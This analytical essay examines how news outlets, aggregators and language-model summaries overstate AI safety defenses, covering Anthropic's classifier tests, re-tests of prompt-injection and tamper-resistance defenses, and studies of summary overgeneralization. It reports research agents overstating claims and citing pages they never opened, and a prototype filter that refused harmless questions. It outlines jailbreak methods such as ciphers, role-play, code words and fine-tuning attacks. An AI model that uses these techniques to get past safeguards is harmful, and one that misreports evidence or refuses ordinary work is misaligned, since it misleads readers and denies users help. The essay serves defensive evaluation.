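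MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* mentions only the bounty program as a test and then reports that the jailbreak success rate fell to 4.4%, so readers would naturally conclude that human attackers succeeded 4.4% of the time. The headline is also misleading, because "anymore" implies that the filters already protected the Claude that people were using, whereas Anthropic wrote about deploying them on its production systems "in the future".

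In TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks*, the confusion of systems shows up as a contradiction. The article reports a minimal effect on performance and later mentions "impractically high refusal rates", with no explanation that the second phrase describes the prototype. TechRadar also wrote that the filters brought an 81.6% reduction in successful jailbreaks. That is the difference between 86% and 4.4% in percentage points. As a share of the original successes, the reduction was

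$$\frac{86 - 4.4}{86} \approx 95\%$$

so this error made the defense look worse than the test had shown. Some mistakes in the coverage were ordinary carelessness with numbers, and they did not all favor the company.

MIT Technology Review's article, which SecurityInfoWatch also ran as *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), had the most original reporting. It described the two tests separately, but called the system "the shield" in both and mentioned newer versions only later. It quoted Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had taken part in the bounty program and found that the prototype often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. Robey also described the result more carefully than most headlines did, as robustness against attacks "known to bypass most other production models". Yuekang Li,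 a researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggested that a user could get past the filters by writing in cipher.

The article's one important slip was to report that nobody had got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions. That is true of any single jailbreak report if an answer has to be as detailed as an unguarded model's. If an answer needs only half that detail, nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. The testers were not trying to meet the stricter standard, because Anthropic paid them by the lower one and told them only which answers had met it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that with enough incentive the testers might have found stronger attacks.

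The Decoder distinguished between the systems in a short article. It wrote that the "initial version" had flagged too many innocent requests and used too much computing power, and it linked the 10,000 prompts to "an improved version".

| Story | Keeps the two systems apart | Mentions the prototype's excessive refusals | Passes on a warning that some jailbreaks may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | No | No | Yes, in the last paragraph |
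| MIT Technology Review | Partly | Yes, from a tester | Yes |
| MSPoweruser | No | No | No, only a general remark about attackers |
| TechRadar | No | Yes, without identifying the prototype | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the six checks for overstatement, the five stories did best on who ran the test, since all made clear that the results were Anthropic's, and worst on whether the attacker could adapt. None explained that the 10,000 prompts were a fixed list, or that human attackers had never tried the version of the classifiers that those prompts tested. None mentioned that this version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's post had also omitted this, so the reporters repeated its overstatement, much as health reporters do with university press releases. The paper was available, and VentureBeat and TechRadar had evidently read some of it, because both described attack strategies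 that appear in the paper but not in the post.

The five stories also left out the prize money that Anthropic paid. The post mentions a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and several stories repeated the figure and added that nobody had succeeded. According to Sharma and colleagues, payments rose with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all. Almost $3,000 of that was for filling in surveys, so about $92,000 went to people whose jailbreaks had worked on some of the questions.

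Other outlets avoided the problem by writing about Anthropic's invitation to the public. The headlines in BGR (*Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI*) and Techzine (*Anthropic challenges users to jailbreak AI model*) don't claim any protection, and heise online told readers that users would test the filters. Such headlines are still interesting, and they are probably the least likely to overstate a new defense.

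### Willison's objection

On launch day, Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that he was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty program asked for a single universal jailbreak. Willison thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" in the protection.

The paper's numbers support this. Four reports described successful jailbreaks for the most resistant of the ten questions, and more than 30 did for the easiest. Someone who wanted only the answer to the easiest question would have had little reason to care that no method worked on all ten. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six questions by combining several jailbreaks, as real attackers could.

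Sharma and colleagues reply first that many partial successes were weaker than they looked. Testers reworded a dangerous question until it sounded harmless, or asked for very long answers that gained points from the automatic grader just by being long. The researchers concluded that the testers had mostly exploited the grading, not the filters. This is plausible, but it also means that the test measured partial success poorly, so it can't show that the gaps were harmless.

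The other reply rests on the threat Sharma and colleagues had in mind. They model building a weapon as a series of steps and assume that an attacker as good as the best tester has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If every step needs a detailed answer and the chances are independent, the attacker gets through ten steps with probability $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its assumptions favor the defense in one respect, since an attacker who fails at a step can try another jailbreak or look that step up elsewhere. The argument still gives a reason to treat a universal jailbreak as worse than a partial one, but it doesn't justify reporting the absence of universal jailbreaks as the absence of jailbreaks. Readers are likely to conclude that there were no jailbreaks at all from a story that says nobody cracked the system.

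Anthropic has since moved partway toward Willison's view. In 2026 it published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, and breadth is one of its four measures. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic can also raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough.

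### The public demonstration

The demonstration ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025. Visitors had to get a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar quoted a critic who complained about this. On February 5 Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. VentureBeat reported an early interface bug that let some people advance without jailbreaking the model.

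Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on February 9 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and The Decoder added this to its article. In the results it published on February 13, Anthropic judged one of the four winning methods universal and another borderline. The other two did not meet its criteria for a universal method. Anthropic paid the four winners, one of which was a team of two, a total of $55,000. The successful techniques included role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and, as Li had predicted, ciphers.

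Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of effort, but the 339 include only people who passed at least one level. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, sent more than 800,000 messages and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The filter is reasonable if the aim is to leave out people who tried the demonstration only briefly, but it changes the success rate, since the four winners are 1.2% of 339 people and 0.03% of 13,960. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the 339 simply as the number of participants.

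The demonstration may look like a reversal of the first test, in which nobody had succeeded. But the earlier result had never excluded a failure rate of this size. By the rule of three, no successes among 183 people gives a 95% upper bound of

$$\frac{3}{183} \approx 1.6\%$$

and 4 out of 339, about 1.2%, is below it. If 1.2% had been the true share of people who could beat the prototype, there would have been an 11% chance that all 183 failed. A fairer comparison counts only universal jailbreaks, since that was the goal of the first test. One in 339 is 0.3%, and at that rate 183 people would all have failed 58% of the time.

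This arithmetic shows only that the two results are compatible, because the tests differed in almost everything that could affect the rate. The demonstration covered chemical weapons, as did the updated version, while the prototype covered more kinds of weapon and refused far more. The demonstration also had eight questions instead of ten and lasted one week instead of two months. Its participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer had passed, while the bounty hunters mostly had one resubmission after feedback. The participants in the two tests were also counted differently. A person could be counted among the 183 after being blocked three times, but among the 339 only after succeeding at something.

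Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because a criminal has no grader and can check a recipe only by following it. The company also said it would normally watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters and would patch the weaknesses they found. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to the feedback given in the bounty program. The demonstration was still enough to show that "nobody could" had depended on who was trying and for how long, and the stories written on February 3 were out of date within a week.

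### Raising the cost of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute later found universal jailbreaks against the deployed classifiers and reported them in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard of its bounty program.

Anthropic says the filters are meant to make attacks harder. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, told MIT Technology Review at the launch, "We're not saying the system is bulletproof." He focused on how much effort a jailbreak would take, because enough effort would deter many people. UK AISI likewise notes that the classifiers are designed to resist less skilled attackers with less time. This is a sensible goal for a security system, and a single successful attack doesn't show that the filters fail to meet it. But testing it takes different evidence from the figures in most of the launch coverage, because a 4.4% success rate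 on a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure how many hours a determined person would need.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, reports further tests of the 2025 design, with separate input and output filters, on a newer Claude model. Testers found four universal jailbreaks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Some testers got a forbidden question past the input filter by scattering it across computer code and telling the model to put it back together. Others had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the output filter did not flag the answers.

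The new design's main change is a filter that reads the answer together with the question, which makes code words easier to recognize. To limit computing, a very lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a filter that needs more computing. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computing. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak and only one attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

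This is probably a real improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the totals make it look. Testers had found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older design. At that rate, they would find 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries. If the discoveries were independent, a system no better than the old one would still have had about a 32% chance ($e^{-1.14}$) of showing none. Cunningham and colleagues also had a warning from an intermediate version. Participants in its bounty program found no universal jailbreak, but expert testers from outside the program then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

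The size of the reported drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system, "an 87% drop" from the original system's 0.38% in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic. Measured against that rate, the drop is about a third.

In the same January 2026 announcement, Anthropic combined tests it had separated a year earlier. It credited "the first generation of the classifiers" with the fall from 86% to 4.4%, then wrote that people had found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty program. The original bounty program had found none, and the universal jailbreak came from the public demonstration. Readers who rely on the 2026 summary get a shorter history than the 2025 post gives, and one that makes the defense look worse.

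Such filters are now a standard part of Anthropic's products. By May 2025 Anthropic was running a new bounty program on the classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that these filters extend the earlier work and that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests.

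There is still no agreement on what counts as beating the classifiers. In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. A different jailbreak prompted US export controls on the model, and Anthropic brought it back in July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique used in that jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", which properly limits the claim to one known technique.

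False alarms have also remained a problem. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to block virology and toxicology questions.

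## How aggregators and automatic summaries shorten the claim

Aggregators do less original work than the journalists who wrote their own stories about Anthropic's classifiers. An aggregator may republish a press release whole, as AlphaGalileo did with North Carolina State's release on model theft, which keeps both the claims and the caveats. Or it may have a writer or a language model turn the release, or a preprint (a paper that researchers post online before peer review), into a short article. A language model can do this in seconds, without anyone opening the paper. A rewritten version is usually shorter than the original and needs a new headline, so it can lose caveats.

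The headline also circulates without the article. Most web pages include a title and a short description, which search engines and social networks usually display when they list or preview the page. Someone who scrolls past a search result may see thirty words. Readers who open the page see the headline first, then perhaps a box of summary points, then the body, so they miss a caveat in the last paragraph unless they read that far.

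### Where "blocks 85%" came from

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon preprint, describes a change that developers can make to an open-weight model before release to make it harder for people who download the model to remove its refusals, a kind of tampering known as abliteration. In September 2026 the site Auton AI News covered the preprint in Voss's *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (2026), which makes a different claim in almost every part of the article.

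| Part of the page | Claim | What Muhamed and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Title for search results and shared links | The tool blocks 85% of attacks | 85.1% is the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 with no defense |
| Search description | Success rates fall "by over 85%" | They fell by 91% to 100% on six model families, for the standard attack only |
| Headline on the page | Attacks cut "to Under 10%" | Correct for the standard attack |
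| Second summary point | From 85% to 1.8% on Llama 3, and under 10% on six families, for the standard attack | Correct |
| Third summary point | From 88.7% to 18% for an automated tool; 65% at worst for attackers who adapt, against 58% for the best trained alternative | Correct |
| Last paragraph | Two in three attempts still succeed when the attacker adapts | 65% of harmful prompts got an answer, at worst |

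The 85% in the title is probably a misreading. It matches the share of harmful prompts that the undefended model answered after the standard attack, and the defense lowered that share to 1.8%. The defense therefore prevented

$$\frac{85.1 - 1.8}{85.1} \approx 98\%$$

of the harmful answers that the attack would otherwise have produced, so for the standard attack the title gives the defense too little credit. It gives far too much for attackers who adapt, since at the worst point the defended model withheld only 35% of the answers. The search description may have a more respectable origin. A fall from 85% to anything below 10% is a cut of at least 88%, so "by over 85%" is true of the standard attack, but the description doesn't mention that there was any other.

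"85% of attacks" also uses the wrong unit. The percentages measure how many harmful prompts a tampered model answers, not how many people try to tamper and fail. Someone who has a copy that answers 65% of harmful prompts has mostly succeeded, and can keep using that copy. Voss makes the same mistake in the body by turning the 65% into "roughly two in three attempts".

The body of the article is otherwise careful. Voss calls the standard attack the easy case, says that how much the gap between 65% and 58% matters depends on the threat model, and points out more than once that all the tests were the inventors' own. The article also warns that attackers with different methods might get through. None of the five launch stories about Anthropic's classifiers was as clear about adaptive attackers. But someone who sees the article only as a search result gets the one wrong number on the page without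 any of these caveats.

Some limits are missing even from the body, and most of these are also missing from the preprint's abstract. Both Voss and the abstract give the 18% for the automated tool with no comparison, although one of the trained alternatives held the same tool to 1.3%. Both also omit that the 1.8% and the 65% belong to different versions of the defense. The 1.8% is for the simplest version and averages three automatic judges, while the 65% is for a more elaborate version and comes from one judge.

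Muhamed and colleagues also assume an attacker who doesn't retrain the model and has no copy from before the defense was added. The preprint therefore has no evidence about retraining, the attack that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. The second assumption fails for the models tested in the preprint, since anyone can still download the originals without the defense, but it could hold for a new model. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most real tampering relies on ready-made tools, and that making those tools less effective is worthwhile even if determined attackers get through. They call the defense "not a complete safety guarantee", but in an appendix.

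### A filter with a 98.71% success rate

An aggregator that works from a paper's abstract can pass on only the caveats in it. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (Muhaimin and Mastorakis, 2025) describes a filter that checks users' prompts for suspicious words, encoded text and signs of manipulation. The abstract reports a 98.71% success rate at identifying such material but doesn't describe the test. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Defending AI Against Adversarial Attacks* gives the figure twice, also without describing the test, and the rest of the page consists of general remarks about AI risk.

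The figure is an average over five fixed lists of malicious prompts, weighted by length. The filter caught between 87.89% and 99.73% of the prompts, depending on the list. About 90% of the prompts came from a single list, so its score largely determines the average. The published rates and list lengths give 98.56% rather than the reported figure, so the decimals mean little. The highest score was on a list that Muhaimin and Mastorakis had also used to choose the filter's suspicious words. They didn't measure how often the filter flags harmless prompts.

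Even when the system flags a prompt, it passes the prompt to the language model with a summary of research on attacks, and the model may still answer. Muhaimin and Mastorakis found that the system raised five models' refusal rates on harmful prompts from between 0% and 4% to between 1% and 17%, with a largest gain of 13 percentage points. They counted stock refusal phrases, so they may have missed some refusals, and a model can give a harmless answer without refusing. Still, a reader who takes 98.71% as the share of attacks that fail will badly overestimate the protection.

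In both cases the aggregator covered the main limits about as well as the abstract did. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and a caveat in the abstract isn't always repeated. Oxford's press office left out one from O'Brien and colleagues' abstract. Still, a researcher who wants a limit to reach aggregators should probably put it in the abstract, next to the number it qualifies.

Better-known outlets make similar mistakes. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, by computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, draws on over 50 articles from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Four of the pitfalls fit the examples here: misreporting what a study found, reusing the wording of publicity material, playing down limitations, and giving performance figures without caveats. One of their cases is a 2019 CNN story whose headline suggested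 that AI may diagnose disease as well as specialists. The underlying study had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the story called this finding the real message.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't count how often each pitfall occurred, so their checklist doesn't show what share of AI stories mislead. The examples they discuss date from 2019 to 2021, and none is about a defense against attacks.

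### When a language model writes the summary

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often language models state broad conclusions when summarizing research. The study collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts from a set of 200 in leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category instead of the group studied, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Changing "our filter blocked" to "the filter blocks" is the same shift to the present tense.

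Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The newer models, which summarized only the 100 medical abstracts, varied widely:

| Source of the text | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
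| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Overall, asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). But Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one such instruction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with it. They suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may backfire, like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

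They also recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, which is weaker support than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differed by only one summary but happened to fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40% is still double the rate in the abstracts.

For a human benchmark, Peters and Chin-Yee used expert summaries of the 100 full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The 600 machine summaries of the same articles, by several versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and by DeepSeek, had 4.85 times the experts' odds of a broad conclusion. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities,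 the same problem as in the 2014 study of press releases. If 30% of the expert summaries had been broad, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68% of the machine summaries were broad, a little more than double.

The comparison also makes human writers in general look more accurate than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee note that specialists write the digest for other specialists, and that a press office might have more reason to exaggerate. The study did not compare a language model with writers who turn preprints into short articles for aggregators, so it remains unclear whether replacing those writers with a model makes the articles worse.

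News coverage also broadened the study's findings. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the "five times" figure to versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and to all 4,900 summaries, but the comparison with experts involved only 600 summaries and no Llama model. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* reported that models "like ChatGPT and DeepSeek" draw inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. That figure was for Llama, and it measured how often conclusions became broader than the original, which does not necessarily make them inaccurate.

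Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether a broader conclusion is a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalizations are justified, and they didn't try to judge which ones were. Grawitch's objection is somewhat persuasive in medicine, where a drug that lowered blood sugar last year will probably lower it next year. It is much less persuasive for AI defenses, because attackers can study a defense once it is public.

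Language models may write overly broad summaries because they overrate general statements. *Generics in science communication* suggests this explanation but does not establish it. In the study, language models gave scientific conclusions higher ratings than either laypeople or scientists did.

### Systems that cite pages they haven't opened

The models in the 2025 study are now old. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems on the harder task of searching the web and writing a long report with citations. The researchers extracted each report's main conclusions and used language models to collect evidence for and against each one from the cited documents. Another model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger than its sources.

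Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had done best in 2025, so advice about which company's model to trust goes out of date quickly, although the 2025 task was too different for a direct comparison.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A person who scored a sample without knowing which system had written each conclusion agreed there was a material problem in only 62% of the cases the judging model had flagged. Two human scorers also disagreed with each other fairly often. The large differences between systems are probably more reliable than any single rate, because the same judge scored every system.

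Singha Roy and colleagues found one likely cause in the logs. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the systems, opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An agent that looked up the Carnegie Mellon defense from excerpts alone could find Auton AI News's title and description, which both give 85%, and never see the 65%.

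They then had both systems write the reports again, sometimes with the full text of the cited documents, sometimes with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, and sometimes with both. These are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
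| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions helped here, whereas the request for accuracy in the 2025 study mostly backfired. The models are newer and the wording is different, so it's hard to say which change mattered. A plausible reading of the table is that a model can't restore a caveat missing from its input, and often omits one that is there unless instructed to include it. Even with both aids, a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions were too strong.

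*SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers and summaries, offers more favorable evidence. Two specialists checked 223 machine-written statements of what 50 papers had contributed, and rated 91.7% as fully supported by the paper and none as unsupported. Writing these statements is much easier than weighing conflicting sources, since each had to match only one paper. As in the 2014 study of press releases, a statement that repeats a paper's overstatement also counts as accurate, so a model could pass by copying the 98.71% from Muhaimin and Mastorakis's abstract.

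In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover what is missing. Auton AI News does well by this standard for anyone who opens the article, since the third summary point gives the adaptive result. Quantum Zeitgeist links to the paper, so a determined reader could find the refusal rates there, but nothing on its page suggests that the 98.71% figure needs checking.

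## What happened when published defenses were tested again

An accurate summary of a paper can still mislead readers if the paper's own test was too easy. The usual way to check is a re-test, in which other people normally evaluate the published defense again with stronger attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published re-tests of twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the re-tests, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

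### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

The group mostly kept each original paper's test and chose the attack it thought most likely to work. Some attacks were programs that revise their attempts after seeing the results, and others came from people. The ideas behind the attacks were already known. Attacking programs sometimes find ways to make the automatic judge score a failed attack as a success, so the researchers also checked the attacks scored as successes by hand.

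| Approach | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter that flags attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
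| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

Attacks from fixed lists had succeeded far less often. On one standard list, the success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching was as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% for their defense.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable across defenses, so the table is not a ranking. The definition of success varied between rows. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a phrase the attacker wanted, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to produce a harmful answer. For several other defenses, the attacker had to make an AI agent take an unauthorized action, such as deleting a file. Readers therefore can't conclude from PIGuard's 71% that it is safer than Circuit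 Breakers, which was tested with a different attack on a different task.

The rise from 1% to 95% also reflects both attacks better suited to the defense and many more tries, so the 95% is not the chance that a single prompt gets through. In one of the automatic methods, the program got 32 sessions of five tries each on every test case, with feedback after each try. Against the filters, it also had access to the filter's suspicion rating for each attempt, which ordinary users often can't see.

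Nasr and colleagues also ran a public prompt injection competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The organizers didn't tell participants whether a defense was in place, but participants could watch what the agent did and try again. Together, participants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected set of scenarios attempted by both the participants and the group's search program, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. A defense can therefore withstand a fairly strong automatic attack in some scenarios and still fail once enough people try to break it.

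The 100% is a collective score, not a typical participant's, because a challenge counted as beaten once any one of hundreds of people succeeded. For a widely used product, though, the collective score is arguably the relevant one, since many people will attack the product and any of them can publish what worked. The counts of successful attacks, 265 against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON, are less informative because they depend on how many people tried each challenge and how often.

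Several of the re-testers work for companies that sell AI models with their own safeguards, which could give them a reason to make other people's defenses look bad. Their choice of targets counts against this, because it included Model Armor, a Google product, and Prompt Sandwiching, for which Nasr and colleagues cite their coauthor Sander Schulhoff as the source.

### The "new trick" for open models

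On August 2, 2024, WIRED published Knight's *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI* (2024). The trick was Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defense meant to stop attackers from retraining an open-weight model to restore dangerous knowledge or willingness to help with harmful requests. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) had first posted their paper on TAR, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, online the day before.

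TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that makes a model bad at a subject such as weapons-related biology. The developers then simulate short attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps and keep adjusting the original model so that these attacks accomplish less. In symbols, they look for parameters θ that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \text{average of } L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \; + \; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

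where attack(θ) stands for the parameters after a simulated attack. The first term is large when the attack has worked, and the second is large when the model has lost ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each counts. The hope is that a model trained against short attacks will also resist longer ones.

In their main test, Tamirisa and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Without any defense, the model scored 70.5% on the biology part, where guessing would give 25%. In a version of the paper dated August 8, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tried 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long.

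The same version contained two results that fit poorly with WIRED's headline. TAR did not stop one type of fine-tuning, a weakness the team thought future work could "easily" fix. The team also tested whether a tampered model would still refuse harmful requests, which is probably closer to what most readers understand by misuse. After tampering, attacks got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. "Could" in the headline was a fair hedge about whether the method would work, but "the misuse of open source AI" covers far more than retraining a model to pass an exam.

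One of the project's leaders was still confident that October. In a talk also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) told researchers, "This method actually works, which was crazy and surprising". Mazeika said that the model had lost some general ability but did not mention the type of fine-tuning that TAR had failed to stop.

In December 2024, a group from Princeton and Google released *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested TAR and a similar defense, RepNoise. The group assumed the same attacker as the original papers, one who only fine-tunes the model, and started from the original code and the models that the developers had released. For TAR, they repeated three of the original paper's attacks five times each, with the training examples in a random order each time.

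The published scores fell within the range of the repeated runs, so Tamirisa and colleagues had evidently not misreported anything. But they had reported two of the three attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success, with a score of about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run. Even if only a third of runs succeed, five runs have an 87% chance of including a success.

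RepNoise had the same problem. Its developers had reported that a defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In some repeated runs, the defended model became about as harmful as an undefended one. With both defenses, the suppressed abilities also largely returned after training on material that didn't cover them. Qi and colleagues therefore doubt the developers' suggestion that these methods remove information from a model.

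They also criticize how the TAR paper summarized its results. Its main table gave the average score over all 28 attacks, but 20 of these were variations on one approach with one dataset, and only two were of the type that TAR couldn't stop. Suppose those two restored the full 70% and the other 26 left the model at the level of guessing. The average would be

$$\frac{2 \times 70 + 26 \times 25}{28} \approx 28\%$$

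which looks like an almost perfect defense. A real attacker would use one of the two attacks that work. For a press officer or journalist, the average is the natural number to quote, but for security the worst case matters more.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) narrowed their claims in the final version of their paper, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. They changed "thousands of steps" in the abstract to "hundreds of steps", and the standard attack now lasted 500 steps. In August they had called tamper-resistance "a tractable problem", but in the final version they wrote that progress on it was possible.

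In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with finding that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training examples, and they confirm the finding. They traced their earlier results to a software fault that made their tests reuse orderings from training. They also found forbidden material in a supposedly harmless dataset and trained new models without it. The appendix doesn't explain why the abstract was reworded, and the dates alone don't establish that the re-test prompted the change.

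The 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues describe do not refute the final paper's claim, which is about 500 steps. The TAR model's biology score averaged 35.2% over 26 attacks, while models with four other defenses averaged between 61% and 66%. Still, six of the 26 attacks raised the TAR model's score above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%. The defense also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Qi and colleagues found that the revised model had also become too cautious about harmless biology and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

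The difference between 500 and 1,000 steps is also small in practice. At the pace of the 17-hour attack on the filtered models that the University of Oxford publicized, 500 more steps would take less than an hour, although steps in the two attacks are not exactly equivalent.

Qi and colleagues consulted both sets of developers, tested the newer TAR model at its developers' request, and acknowledged that such defenses may still make attacks harder. They objected to claims that didn't state a defense's limits, which could give policymakers and companies "a false sense of security". They pointed to safe certification, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. If TAR's developers had likewise specified a type of attack and a number of steps, a later failure at 1,000 steps would have been much less surprising.

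### What the counts prove

Years before the language-model studies, researchers re-testing defenses in image recognition had found similar failures. An adversarial example is an input, such as a slightly altered photograph, that a person would read correctly but a model gets wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined methods for detecting such inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

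| Re-test | How the defenses were selected | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Recent detection methods from seven papers | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Defenses accepted at one conference | 9 | 7 |
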